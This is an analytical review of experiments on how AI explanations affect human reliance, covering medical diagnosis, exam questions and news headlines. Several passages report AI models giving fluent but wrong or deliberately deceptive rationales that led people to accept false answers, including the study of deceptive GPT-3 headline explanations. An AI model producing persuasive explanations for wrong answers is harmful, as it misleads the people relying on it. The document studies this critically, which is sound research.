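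Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier, less encouraging LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues. A language model's responses improved people's accuracy by 10%, but people were still 4% less accurate than the model, which was right half the time. Rationales may suit tasks based on written arguments, but people won't necessarily use them well.

### The experiments side by side

In the table below, "when right" marks reliance figures that cover only correct predictions. The figures for electricity forecasts assume that normal and corrupted data are equally common, and calling a forecast reliable counts as relying on it. A dash marks a missing figure.

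| Task | What people saw | Accuracy | Reliance | Predictor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and incomes (Marusich and colleagues) | Prediction alone | No detectable difference between groups | Comparison group | 67–76% |
| | Neutral rationale | As above | Higher (p = 0.03) | 67–76% |
| | Mildly persuasive rationale | As above | Higher, but within chance | 67–76% |
| | Propaganda | As above | Lower than with neutral text | 67–76% |
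| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | Overall verdict | 61.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| | Overall verdict and rationale | 63.9% | 68.9% | 75% |
| | Three verdicts | 63.1% | 70.0% | 75% |
| | Three verdicts and rationales | 66.9% | 74.1% | 75% |
| Competition entries (Lane and colleagues) | Recommendation alone | Better than unaided people | Higher than unaided agreement | — |
| | Recommendation and rationale | No better than recommendation alone | Higher still | — |
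| Puzzles in stages (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance*) | After the prediction | 49.8% | 65% when right, if first answers differed | 52% if first answers differed |
| | After a rationale or heatmap | 48.8% | 62% when right, if first answers differed | 52% if first answers differed |
| LSAT questions (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance*) | Prediction alone | 48.5% | 62.5% when right | 60% |
| | Prediction and rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% when right | 60% |
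| Electricity forecasts, with language models as readers (Lukassen and colleagues) | Forecast and SHAP contributions | 62.5% | 82.5% | 50% |
| | The same with a rationale | 56.7% | 91.7% | 50% |

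## Do explanations help in medical diagnosis?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special training for their task. Doctors might make better use of explanations, because they can check the stated reasons against what they know about a disease.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main figures that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes from the published article match those in the preprint.

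### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs, each showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The predictions came from an image classifier the researchers had trained. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about exactly ten of the 12 (83.3%), close to its normal accuracy.

One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The other groups saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction, three similar photographs, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and asked it only to explain that answer to a lay person. For one harmless but unusual-looking mole that the classifier had misclassified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half."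 Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the explanation.

People were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with the classifier's help. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw each kind of help.

| What people saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
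| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, both changes mean that people followed the classifier more often. Compared with the prediction alone, rationales lowered discernment slightly, by 6.5 − 4.8 = 1.7 points.

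The news coverage focused on the losses of 21.1 and 14.6 points, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.11), as could the difference between the two gains on right predictions (p = 0.18). Rationales significantly widened the gap between people's gains from right predictions and their losses from wrong ones (p = 0.03). This is fairly good evidence that rationales made people more deferential, but the size of the extra harm remains uncertain.

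Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the classifier was right but they rated its explanation poor, people gained about 11 points more from a rationale than from a heatmap, and about 9 points more than from similar photographs. The p-values for these differences are 0.002 and 0.011 in the preprint's text but 0.020 and 0.041 in its supplementary table. Either way, a fluent rationale seems to persuade lay people even when a specialist would find it unhelpful.

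Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This claim goes further than the preprint's significant results, which compare poor rationales with other poor explanations and do not show that poor rationales persuade people more than good ones do.

### How accurate must the classifier be?

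Rationales added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the classifier was right and cost an extra 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. Let p be the classifier's accuracy. The extra gain repays the extra loss when:

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.575

If people behaved the same way with any classifier, rationales would therefore raise lay people's accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. At 83.3% classifier accuracy, rationales would add 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 ≈ 2.9 points, the same as the difference between the overall gains in the table (7.7 and 4.8). This advantage was not significant (p = 0.10), but it is in the opposite direction from what DHInsights suggests, that explanations may do more harm than good.

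A classifier that was right only 58% of the time shouldn't be helping anyone with this task. At that accuracy, lay people would lose about 1.3 points compared with deciding alone, with or without a rationale. The same arithmetic gives the accuracy at which the help becomes better than nothing:

prediction alone: 14.6 / (8.6 + 14.6) ≈ 63%

prediction with a rationale: 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) ≈ 61%

If a classifier is good enough to show to lay people, these figures support adding the rationale. They support always following the classifier even more strongly, because people with its help were still 7.5 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

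Accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximize here. Across all formats, the classifier's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, a difference well within chance. People raised fewer false alarms but found hardly any more cancers. The break-even figure weights a missed melanoma and an unnecessary trip to the doctor equally, which most patients would not. Someone who cares much more about missed cancers would need to know how rationales affected accuracy on melanomas.

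### Were the physicians really resilient?

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions (atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin), and the rest were drawn from 30 other conditions. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

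Seeing the prediction alone raised clinicians' accuracy by an average of 25.8 points. The gain was 21.6 points when the prediction came with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with a rationale. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of these averages. But the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the prediction with a rationale is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the rationale runs from a 20.7-point loss to a 4.4-point gain. The preprint gives the p-value as 0.27 in one place and 0.21 in another, and neither is significant.

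If the gap is real, it comes from cases where the classifier was right. In those cases, physicians gained about ten points less from the prediction when a rationale accompanied it (p = 0.11). That would mean rationales made physicians less willing to follow the classifier, whereas they made lay people more willing. Physicians may reject a correct diagnosis when the reason given for it doesn't match the photograph, but the experiment didn't test this.

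When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed in any format. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted errors, but accuracy had little room to fall because physicians without help were right only 11.5% of the time on average. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, and each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. That is roughly 48 wrong predictions per group, and at the average unaided accuracy, the physicians would have diagnosed only five or six of those cases correctly on their own.

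A physician could also have copied the classifier's wrong diagnosis without losing any accuracy, because their own diagnosis would usually have been wrong too. To measure resistance to the classifier's errors, researchers would have to count how often physicians typed its wrong answer.

Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task seems to avoid these problems. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the classifier was right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.04). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

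However, a person can meet this definition without deferring to the classifier. Suppose a physician ignores the classifier and is right 11.5% of the time. The chance of getting two wrongly predicted cases wrong is 0.885² ≈ 78%, and for three cases it is 0.885³ ≈ 69%, so roughly three quarters of such physicians would count as deferential. Because the definition partly measures skill, it is not surprising that fewer of the more skilled people were deferential, or that deferential participants did worse before they saw any predictions. Xu and colleagues interpret the latter finding as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may still be true, particularly of lay people, but a better test would track whether each person switched to the classifier's answer.

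Rationales may have given physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 when they saw rationales and 0.08 when they worked without the classifier's help (p = 0.02 for the difference). A doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or refer the patient, so this could be useful even if the diagnoses are no better.

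The physicians were much less accurate than the classifier, which was right about 79% of the time. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time. Copying the classifier's answers would have more than doubled the accuracy of their first diagnoses.

The 79% was artificial, though, because the researchers selected photographs to produce it. In their own tests, the classifier's average accuracy across the four main conditions was only 47.8%. At that accuracy, physicians who refused to copy it would have looked much wiser.

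### Seeing the model's answer first

Half of the groups gave a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's output. The other half saw the output first, answered, and then answered again after it disappeared.

Seeing the classifier's output first made little difference to final accuracy, which changed by 0.5 points among lay people (p = 0.65) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.57). Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that people who saw the output first had worse outcomes when its prediction was wrong. The share of lay people who were deferential was also 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the output first, but the difference was not significant. Among physicians given rationales, the share was 19 points higher.

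That 19-point gap could easily be chance, although anchoring could also produce one. In Columbia's coverage, the lead author, Orson Xu, says it suggests "particularly strong deference," but with about 19 physicians per group, the standard error of such a difference is around 16 points if roughly half of them are deferential.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which general practitioners diagnosed simulated patients more accurately when a computer suggested possible diagnoses at the start. Suggestions hardly helped once the practitioners had formed a hypothesis. These findings are compatible because early suggestions can draw attention to either the right diagnosis or a wrong one.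 The best order probably depends on how often the suggestions are right.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' own radiology trial is the most favourable evidence for rationales in medicine. They recruited 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed diagnoses for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The cases combined a short patient description with CT or MRI images.

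A control group of 24 worked without help, and the other three groups saw output from GPT-4. The standard output gave one diagnosis, the differential output gave five in order of likelihood, and the step-by-step output gave one diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. Radiologists with step-by-step output were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those with standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.04).

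The standard output averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason or a paraphrase of the case, while the step-by-step output averaged 189 words. The trial therefore compares a long explanation with little or no explanation, rather than with a prediction alone.

A larger problem is that asking for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation given with a diagnosis was correct. For the differential output, following GPT-4 means giving its first suggestion as the diagnosis.

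| Output | Radiologists | Gain over control group | GPT-4 alone | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential | 30 | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first suggestion, 80% for all five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step output and 15 with standard output. A single case matters a lot here because radiologists usually accepted its right diagnoses. The percentages and group sizes imply that they accepted about 92.4% of these with step-by-step output and 88.9% with standard output. Right diagnoses that radiologists accepted therefore contributed the following to their accuracy:

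step-by-step: 0.80 × 92.4% ≈ 73.9%

standard: 0.75 × 88.9% ≈ 66.7%

The difference is 7.2 points, which is the step-by-step group's entire advantage, so the cases that GPT-4 got wrong must have contributed about the same to both groups' accuracy. Of the 7.2 points, about 4.6 come from GPT-4 being right about one more case (0.05 × 92.4%) and 2.6 from radiologists accepting its correct diagnoses more often. The extra case added at most 4.6 points, since some radiologists would have diagnosed it correctly anyway.

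Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their data support this when the alternative is a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is the standard output. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of those that came with a faulty explanation in the standard output.

The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step output still had an advantage over standard output (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every group. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step output, 89.6% with standard output and 95.8% with differential output, and the step-by-step group had no significant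 advantage.

The second test is easier to interpret, but it apparently included only eight cases, judging by the percentages. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, it also excludes cases in which GPT-4's help made a bigger difference. So it doesn't show that the reasons were useless. Both tests are consistent with a benefit of a few points or almost none. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics instead, the advantage over standard output was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.08).

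GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so even the best group was right less than 80% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses unchanged would have been more accurate on these 20 cases. It would be rash to do the same with real patients, because the cases came from a published quiz, the radiologists could not examine anyone, and the researchers had left out cases that their panel thought too easy or too hard.

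### Two studies of dermatologists

Dermatologists should be better able than primary care physicians to use an explanation of a skin diagnosis. In a 2024 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a German-led group found that dermatologists were slightly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, but the difference was not significant. Many of the same researchers then ran another study with a better classifier.

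In the second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images, half of them melanomas and half moles. The explanations named visual features that dermatologists use and outlined them on the image. Accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). The gain of 2.8 points is less than one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

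Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. Participants in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them. The classifier was less accurate in the earlier study, at 81% compared with 86.5% in the new one. The earlier explanations also included features that the classifier identified with low confidence, whereas the new study showed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

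These are sensible guesses, but the two studies may not disagree. The same underlying effect could easily produce a small, statistically nonsignificant gain in one and a gain of 2.8 points in the other.

The second study also has a design weakness. Every dermatologist first saw the images with predictions alone, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors are bad at remembering medical images, and they did not tell participants that the images were repeats, so memory is less likely to explain the gain. But practice with the task and familiarity with the classifier could still explain it. To test this, the study needed another group that either saw predictions alone both times or saw the explanations first.

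Some of the gain probably came from following the classifier more. In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with it 109 times out of 753 with predictions alone and 95 times with explanations, so reliance rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. If the classifier was right about 86.5% of these images, as it was in the researchers' wider test, then by the accuracy formula this increase accounts for about 1.4 points, or half the gain. The other half would have to come from better discernment, which is more encouraging than most results with highlighted inputs. Even so, the dermatologists with explanations scored about four points below the classifier's accuracy in the wider test.

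### What expertise changes

An older trial shows that medical training gives limited protection against a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

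These clinicians started with high accuracy, unlike the physicians who diagnosed skin conditions, and their accuracy fell considerably. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians in general recognize a model's mistakes. The radiologists' results also count against that idea. They were experienced specialists, yet when GPT-4 gave a list of five suggestions and the first was wrong, they gave that first suggestion as their answer in most cases.

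More experience within a profession did not reliably increase the gain from explanations either. In the 2024 melanoma study, dermatologists who more often used magnified images gained more from explanations. The 2025 study found no correlation between years of experience and the gain (−0.08, p = 0.55).

Xu and colleagues say their experiments with lay people and physicians can't be compared directly because the tasks were so different. They still give a reasonable account of why expertise should matter. A physician usually has a diagnosis in mind and can use the explanation to test it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

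But having another diagnosis in mind improves accuracy only if that diagnosis is often right. A lay person who rejects a wrong "melanoma" is automatically right, while a primary care physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease must still find the right one among dozens. The physicians in the skin experiment put the right diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where the classifier had already supplied it (33% of all cases, divided by the 79% in which the classifier was right). They would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the classifier's diagnosis. A specialist who is about as good as the model could gain much more from an explanation that shows when to disagree with it.

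## Why do people follow a wrong prediction that is explained?

In several experiments, people given explanations accepted more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. They may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation says. They may also settle on the AI's answer before forming their own view, or read the explanation instead of checking the case. The dilution effect would instead make extra detail weaken a prediction's influence.

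The remedy depends on the cause. If teachers anchor on the AI's answer, a school could have them answer before they see it. That would help less if the teachers are swayed by long explanations.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

If people treat explanations as a sign of competence, longer ones should make them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 179 people, who estimated the probability that language models' answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure".

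People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with only a phrase, and most confident in those with long explanations. To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only a phrase, compared with 50% for guessing. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did, which is evidence that the extra text did not help.

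But long explanations also contain more reasons, which people may have found convincing. Sham explanations are a better test of the competence account. Lai and Tan's heatmap of randomly shaded words increased reliance more than half as much as the real heatmap did.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured how accurate people seem to think an AI is. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five diagnoses, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, which was right about 73.4% of the time, and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

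Suppose that a student initially gives the recommended diagnosis a probability p, that the AI's accuracy is μ, and that its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. By Bayes' rule, the student should then move to:

new probability = pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

If an AI is 73.4% accurate, a student who starts out 20% confident in its answer should move to 73.4%, and one who starts at 40% should move to 88%. Working backwards from a student's actual answers shows how accurate the student seems to have assumed the AI was.

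When GPT-4o was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above its true accuracy of about 73%. Students who saw no explanations treated it as 83.9% accurate, so explanations account for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations raised the assumed accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%.

Some of the excess is reasonable, because a student who rereads the case and sees that the recommended diagnosis fits has good reason to treat it as more than 73% reliable. More worryingly, explanations raised the assumed accuracy by similar amounts for right and wrong recommendations.

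Before each recommendation appeared, the students also predicted how much more certain it would make them. Those in the explanation groups expected to become more certain, by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the competence account, because they could not have been reacting to reasons they had not yet read, but the difference is small.

When a person explains an answer well, that may be a sign that the answer is right. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations helped accurate information spread from person to person, mainly because people gave richer explanations for right answers. A language model can explain a wrong answer as richly as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this, because developers tune models towards the answers people prefer, which tend to be long and detailed.

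The content of an explanation makes some difference, though. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation by GPT-3, and could change their rating. The researchers estimate that wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and that explanations added another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines more when they were explained.

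At least some readers were paying attention to the argument, since these explanations were less persuasive when their reasons did not logically support the verdict. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report that logically invalid explanations reduced belief in false headlines by 0.35 compared with valid ones (p = 0.02). The effect on true headlines was not significant.

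Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than right ones. This is weaker evidence, because they had not planned the comparison in advance and measured only how far each rating moved. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three away from it. The earlier version also included trivia, and its example of a deceptive explanation, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, is true.

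### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring, where people see the AI's answer before forming their own view, can't be the only reason they follow wrong predictions. The medical students and the headline readers had all answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and explanations still moved them further towards wrong answers.

Some of the medical students gave up correct diagnoses. When a student's first diagnosis was right and GPT-4o's was wrong, the student's final probability for the right diagnosis averaged 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations raised the average from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student was wrong and GPT-4o was right.

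More skilled students start with more correct answers that a wrong prediction can lead them to change. Among the quarter of students who were most accurate before seeing any advice, explanations raised accuracy by 4.2 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations left these students worse off overall. However, at GPT-4o's average accuracy of 73.4%, those figures imply a gain of about 0.4 points (0.734 × 4.2 − 0.266 × 10.0).

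Anchoring may still matter in some tasks. When people priced apartments before seeing a model's price, seeing the model's weights no longer did harm. The clearest test would vary both when people give their own answer and whether they see an explanation, to check whether explanations have less influence on people who answer first. The dermatology experiments varied both, but they had too few physicians to answer the question.

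People can also anchor on their own first answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where people predicted whether students would graduate, each doubling of the time spent on the first answer was associated with 18% lower odds of switching when the AI disagreed. The researchers suggest that people became attached to answers they had thought about. But the researchers did not assign thinking times, and some people may have kept their answers because they had better reasons for them.

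### Reading instead of checking

An explanation could also make people feel that somebody has already checked the prediction. If so, they would probably spend less effort on the case and miss errors they could have caught.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* gives evidence that people often skim explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option that contradicted both the student's data and the AI. Of the participants who were given this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. But the researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and matched the AI's, so participants had little reason to read on.

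In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending less time when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

The format of an explanation seemed to matter more than its content. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting the same kind of information in the data table had no significant effect. Among people without experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%).

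These figures are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for written explanations of about 2 to 22 times the odds. The groups also differed in more than their explanations, because the researchers tested the text and bar charts in a later round with a different model.

None of this shows that explanations made people check less. People who saw written explanations spent about four times as long on their second answer as people who saw none, and they may have spent some of that time checking the student's grades. Eye tracking could show whether they looked back at the grades.

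People also need knowledge to check a prediction. On the multiple-choice questions in Steyvers and colleagues' study, people chose the language model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

### Why explanations rarely dilute a prediction

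In the experiments on student records, used cars and hotel reviews, people relied more on good predictions when they saw explanations. This is evidence against the idea that explanations dilute predictions. However, decisions with two options are a weak test of that idea, because a diluted estimate often leads to the same answer.

The medical students' answers are a better test because they are probabilities, which would show such a fall. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of each student's five probabilities, which gives 1 for complete certainty and 0.2 for an even split. When GPT-4o was right, explanations raised the average from 0.890 to 0.922, roughly the difference between giving one diagnosis 94% and giving it 96%. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations raised the average from 0.840 to 0.886. Explanations therefore made beliefs more extreme, whereas dilution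 would have made them less extreme.

This doesn't contradict the original dilution experiments, because they added details that had no bearing on the prediction, while an AI explanation usually gives reasons for it. A medical student who reads that a patient has a high white blood cell count may treat it as further evidence for the recommended diagnosis, even though the recommendation may already be based partly on that count.

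In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people rejected about half of the AI's correct suggestions when these contradicted their first answers. The explanations don't seem to have caused this, since text and bar charts made people more willing to switch.

Explanations seem more likely to reduce reliance when they express doubt or when readers notice something wrong with them. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people were less confident in answers that expressed uncertainty, as the researchers intended. Randomly generated explanations lowered people's trust in a very accurate classifier, and rationales may have led physicians to reject some correct diagnoses of skin conditions. None of these results clearly shows irrelevant detail weakening a good prediction, as the dilution account would require.

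Explanations that are fluent and hard for the reader to check more often increase reliance on the prediction. This pattern is tentative because few of the experiments varied how easy the explanations were to check.

### What it costs to make people more sceptical

Measures against over-reliance can also make people reject correct predictions. Suppose people choose between two options and the predictor is right 75% of the time. A warning that reduces reliance on wrong predictions by 12 percentage points then raises accuracy only if it reduces reliance on correct predictions by less than 4 points.

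In a 2021 experiment on food choices, Buçinca and colleagues restricted access to the AI's recommendations, for example by making people commit to an answer first or wait for the AI's. As Danry and colleagues describe it, these measures significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found them more mentally demanding. People also liked them less than ordinary explanations, according to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*

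Waiting delays every case, including the many where the AI is right. Committing to an answer first also takes time, and may make people defend a wrong one. In the graduation task, where everyone committed first, people switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. The analysis included no group that saw the AI's answer at the start, so it can't show how many correct suggestions people rejected because they had already committed.

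*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared ordinary advice from GPT-4o with three modified versions. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that was sometimes wrong. One group saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. Another saw the words the model was least certain about highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that left them to work out the answer.

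The measures generally reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced reliance on good advice:

- The disclaimer was the only measure that improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. It is also the easiest to add, since the same warning can appear with every answer.
- Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people's impressions of the advice worse. A model can be uncertain about which word to use without being uncertain about its answer, so the highlighting may have been hard to interpret.
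- Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they needed significantly more time.

The disclaimer's results are encouraging, but they come from only two LSAT questions. In some situations, people's confidence also rose more when they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they chose correctly.

Showing probabilities instead of a single answer has a similar trade-off. Some of the medical students saw one recommended diagnosis, while others saw probabilities for several. The table gives the average probability they finally assigned to the right diagnosis. The last column combines the other two, assuming GPT-4o is right 73.4% of the time.

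| What students saw | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One diagnosis with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, showing students probabilities protected them from some of GPT-4o's errors, but they lost about as much overall by giving less weight to its correct diagnoses. Adding explanations removed most of that protection.

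Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough. In their table, across both formats, explanations raised human accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Explanations would therefore help on average whenever the AI was right more than 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 44% of the time. The paper's abstract gives smaller effects, 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would put the threshold at about 52%. With either set of figures, the rule would withhold explanations mainly when the AI was about as likely to be wrong as right.

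Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings people had given when the two happened to match. People's confidence then tracked the model's accuracy better, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they usually didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

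## What can an explanation tell a person that the prediction does not?

An explanation can persuade people without containing anything that would improve their decisions. One way to check whether it contains something useful is to ask how much it would help an ideal user, who makes the best possible decision with whatever information is available.

The value of information is the best expected accuracy with a signal minus the best expected accuracy without it. Suppose 60% of students pass a course. A teacher who knows nothing else should always answer "pass", and will be right 60% of the time. If a model correctly predicts the outcome for 75% of the students who pass and 75% of those who fail, she should follow it, and will be right 75% of the time. The prediction is therefore worth 15 percentage points.

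A signal has value only if it can change a decision. Suppose a teacher thinks a student has an 80% chance of passing, and a report will move her estimate to either 70% or 90%. She will predict "pass" either way, so the report won't improve her accuracy. It could still be valuable if the school tutored every student whose estimated chance was below 75%.

An explanation's value also depends on what the person wants. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers saw an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendations when explanations showed that it penalized non-White or female borrowers. The explanations were informative for someone who cared about fairness, even if acting on them cost the lender money.

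### Why an ideal user needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal user who already has both. This user knows how likely each outcome is for every combination of facts and predictions. Call the case x, the prediction ŷ and the explanation z. Anyone who knows x and ŷ can in principle work out z, so:

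P(outcome | x, ŷ, z) = P(outcome | x, ŷ)

The explanation doesn't change the ideal user's beliefs, so it doesn't change their decisions either. A language model may word its rationale differently each time, but these random differences give no information about the outcome.

By the same argument, the prediction is useless to an ideal user who has all of the model's inputs. Predictions do help real people, so the proof can't show that explanations don't. The proof does imply that an explanation of this kind helps by making up for something the person missed in the case.

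A teacher who skims a student's record might miss twelve absences, and an explanation that mentions them would correct her understanding of the case. Another might notice everything but decide carelessly because he is short of time. An explanation could help him judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and so how much weight to give it. But someone who doesn't know how school records relate to exam results couldn't judge the prediction or the reasons for it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that such a person would have to learn directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

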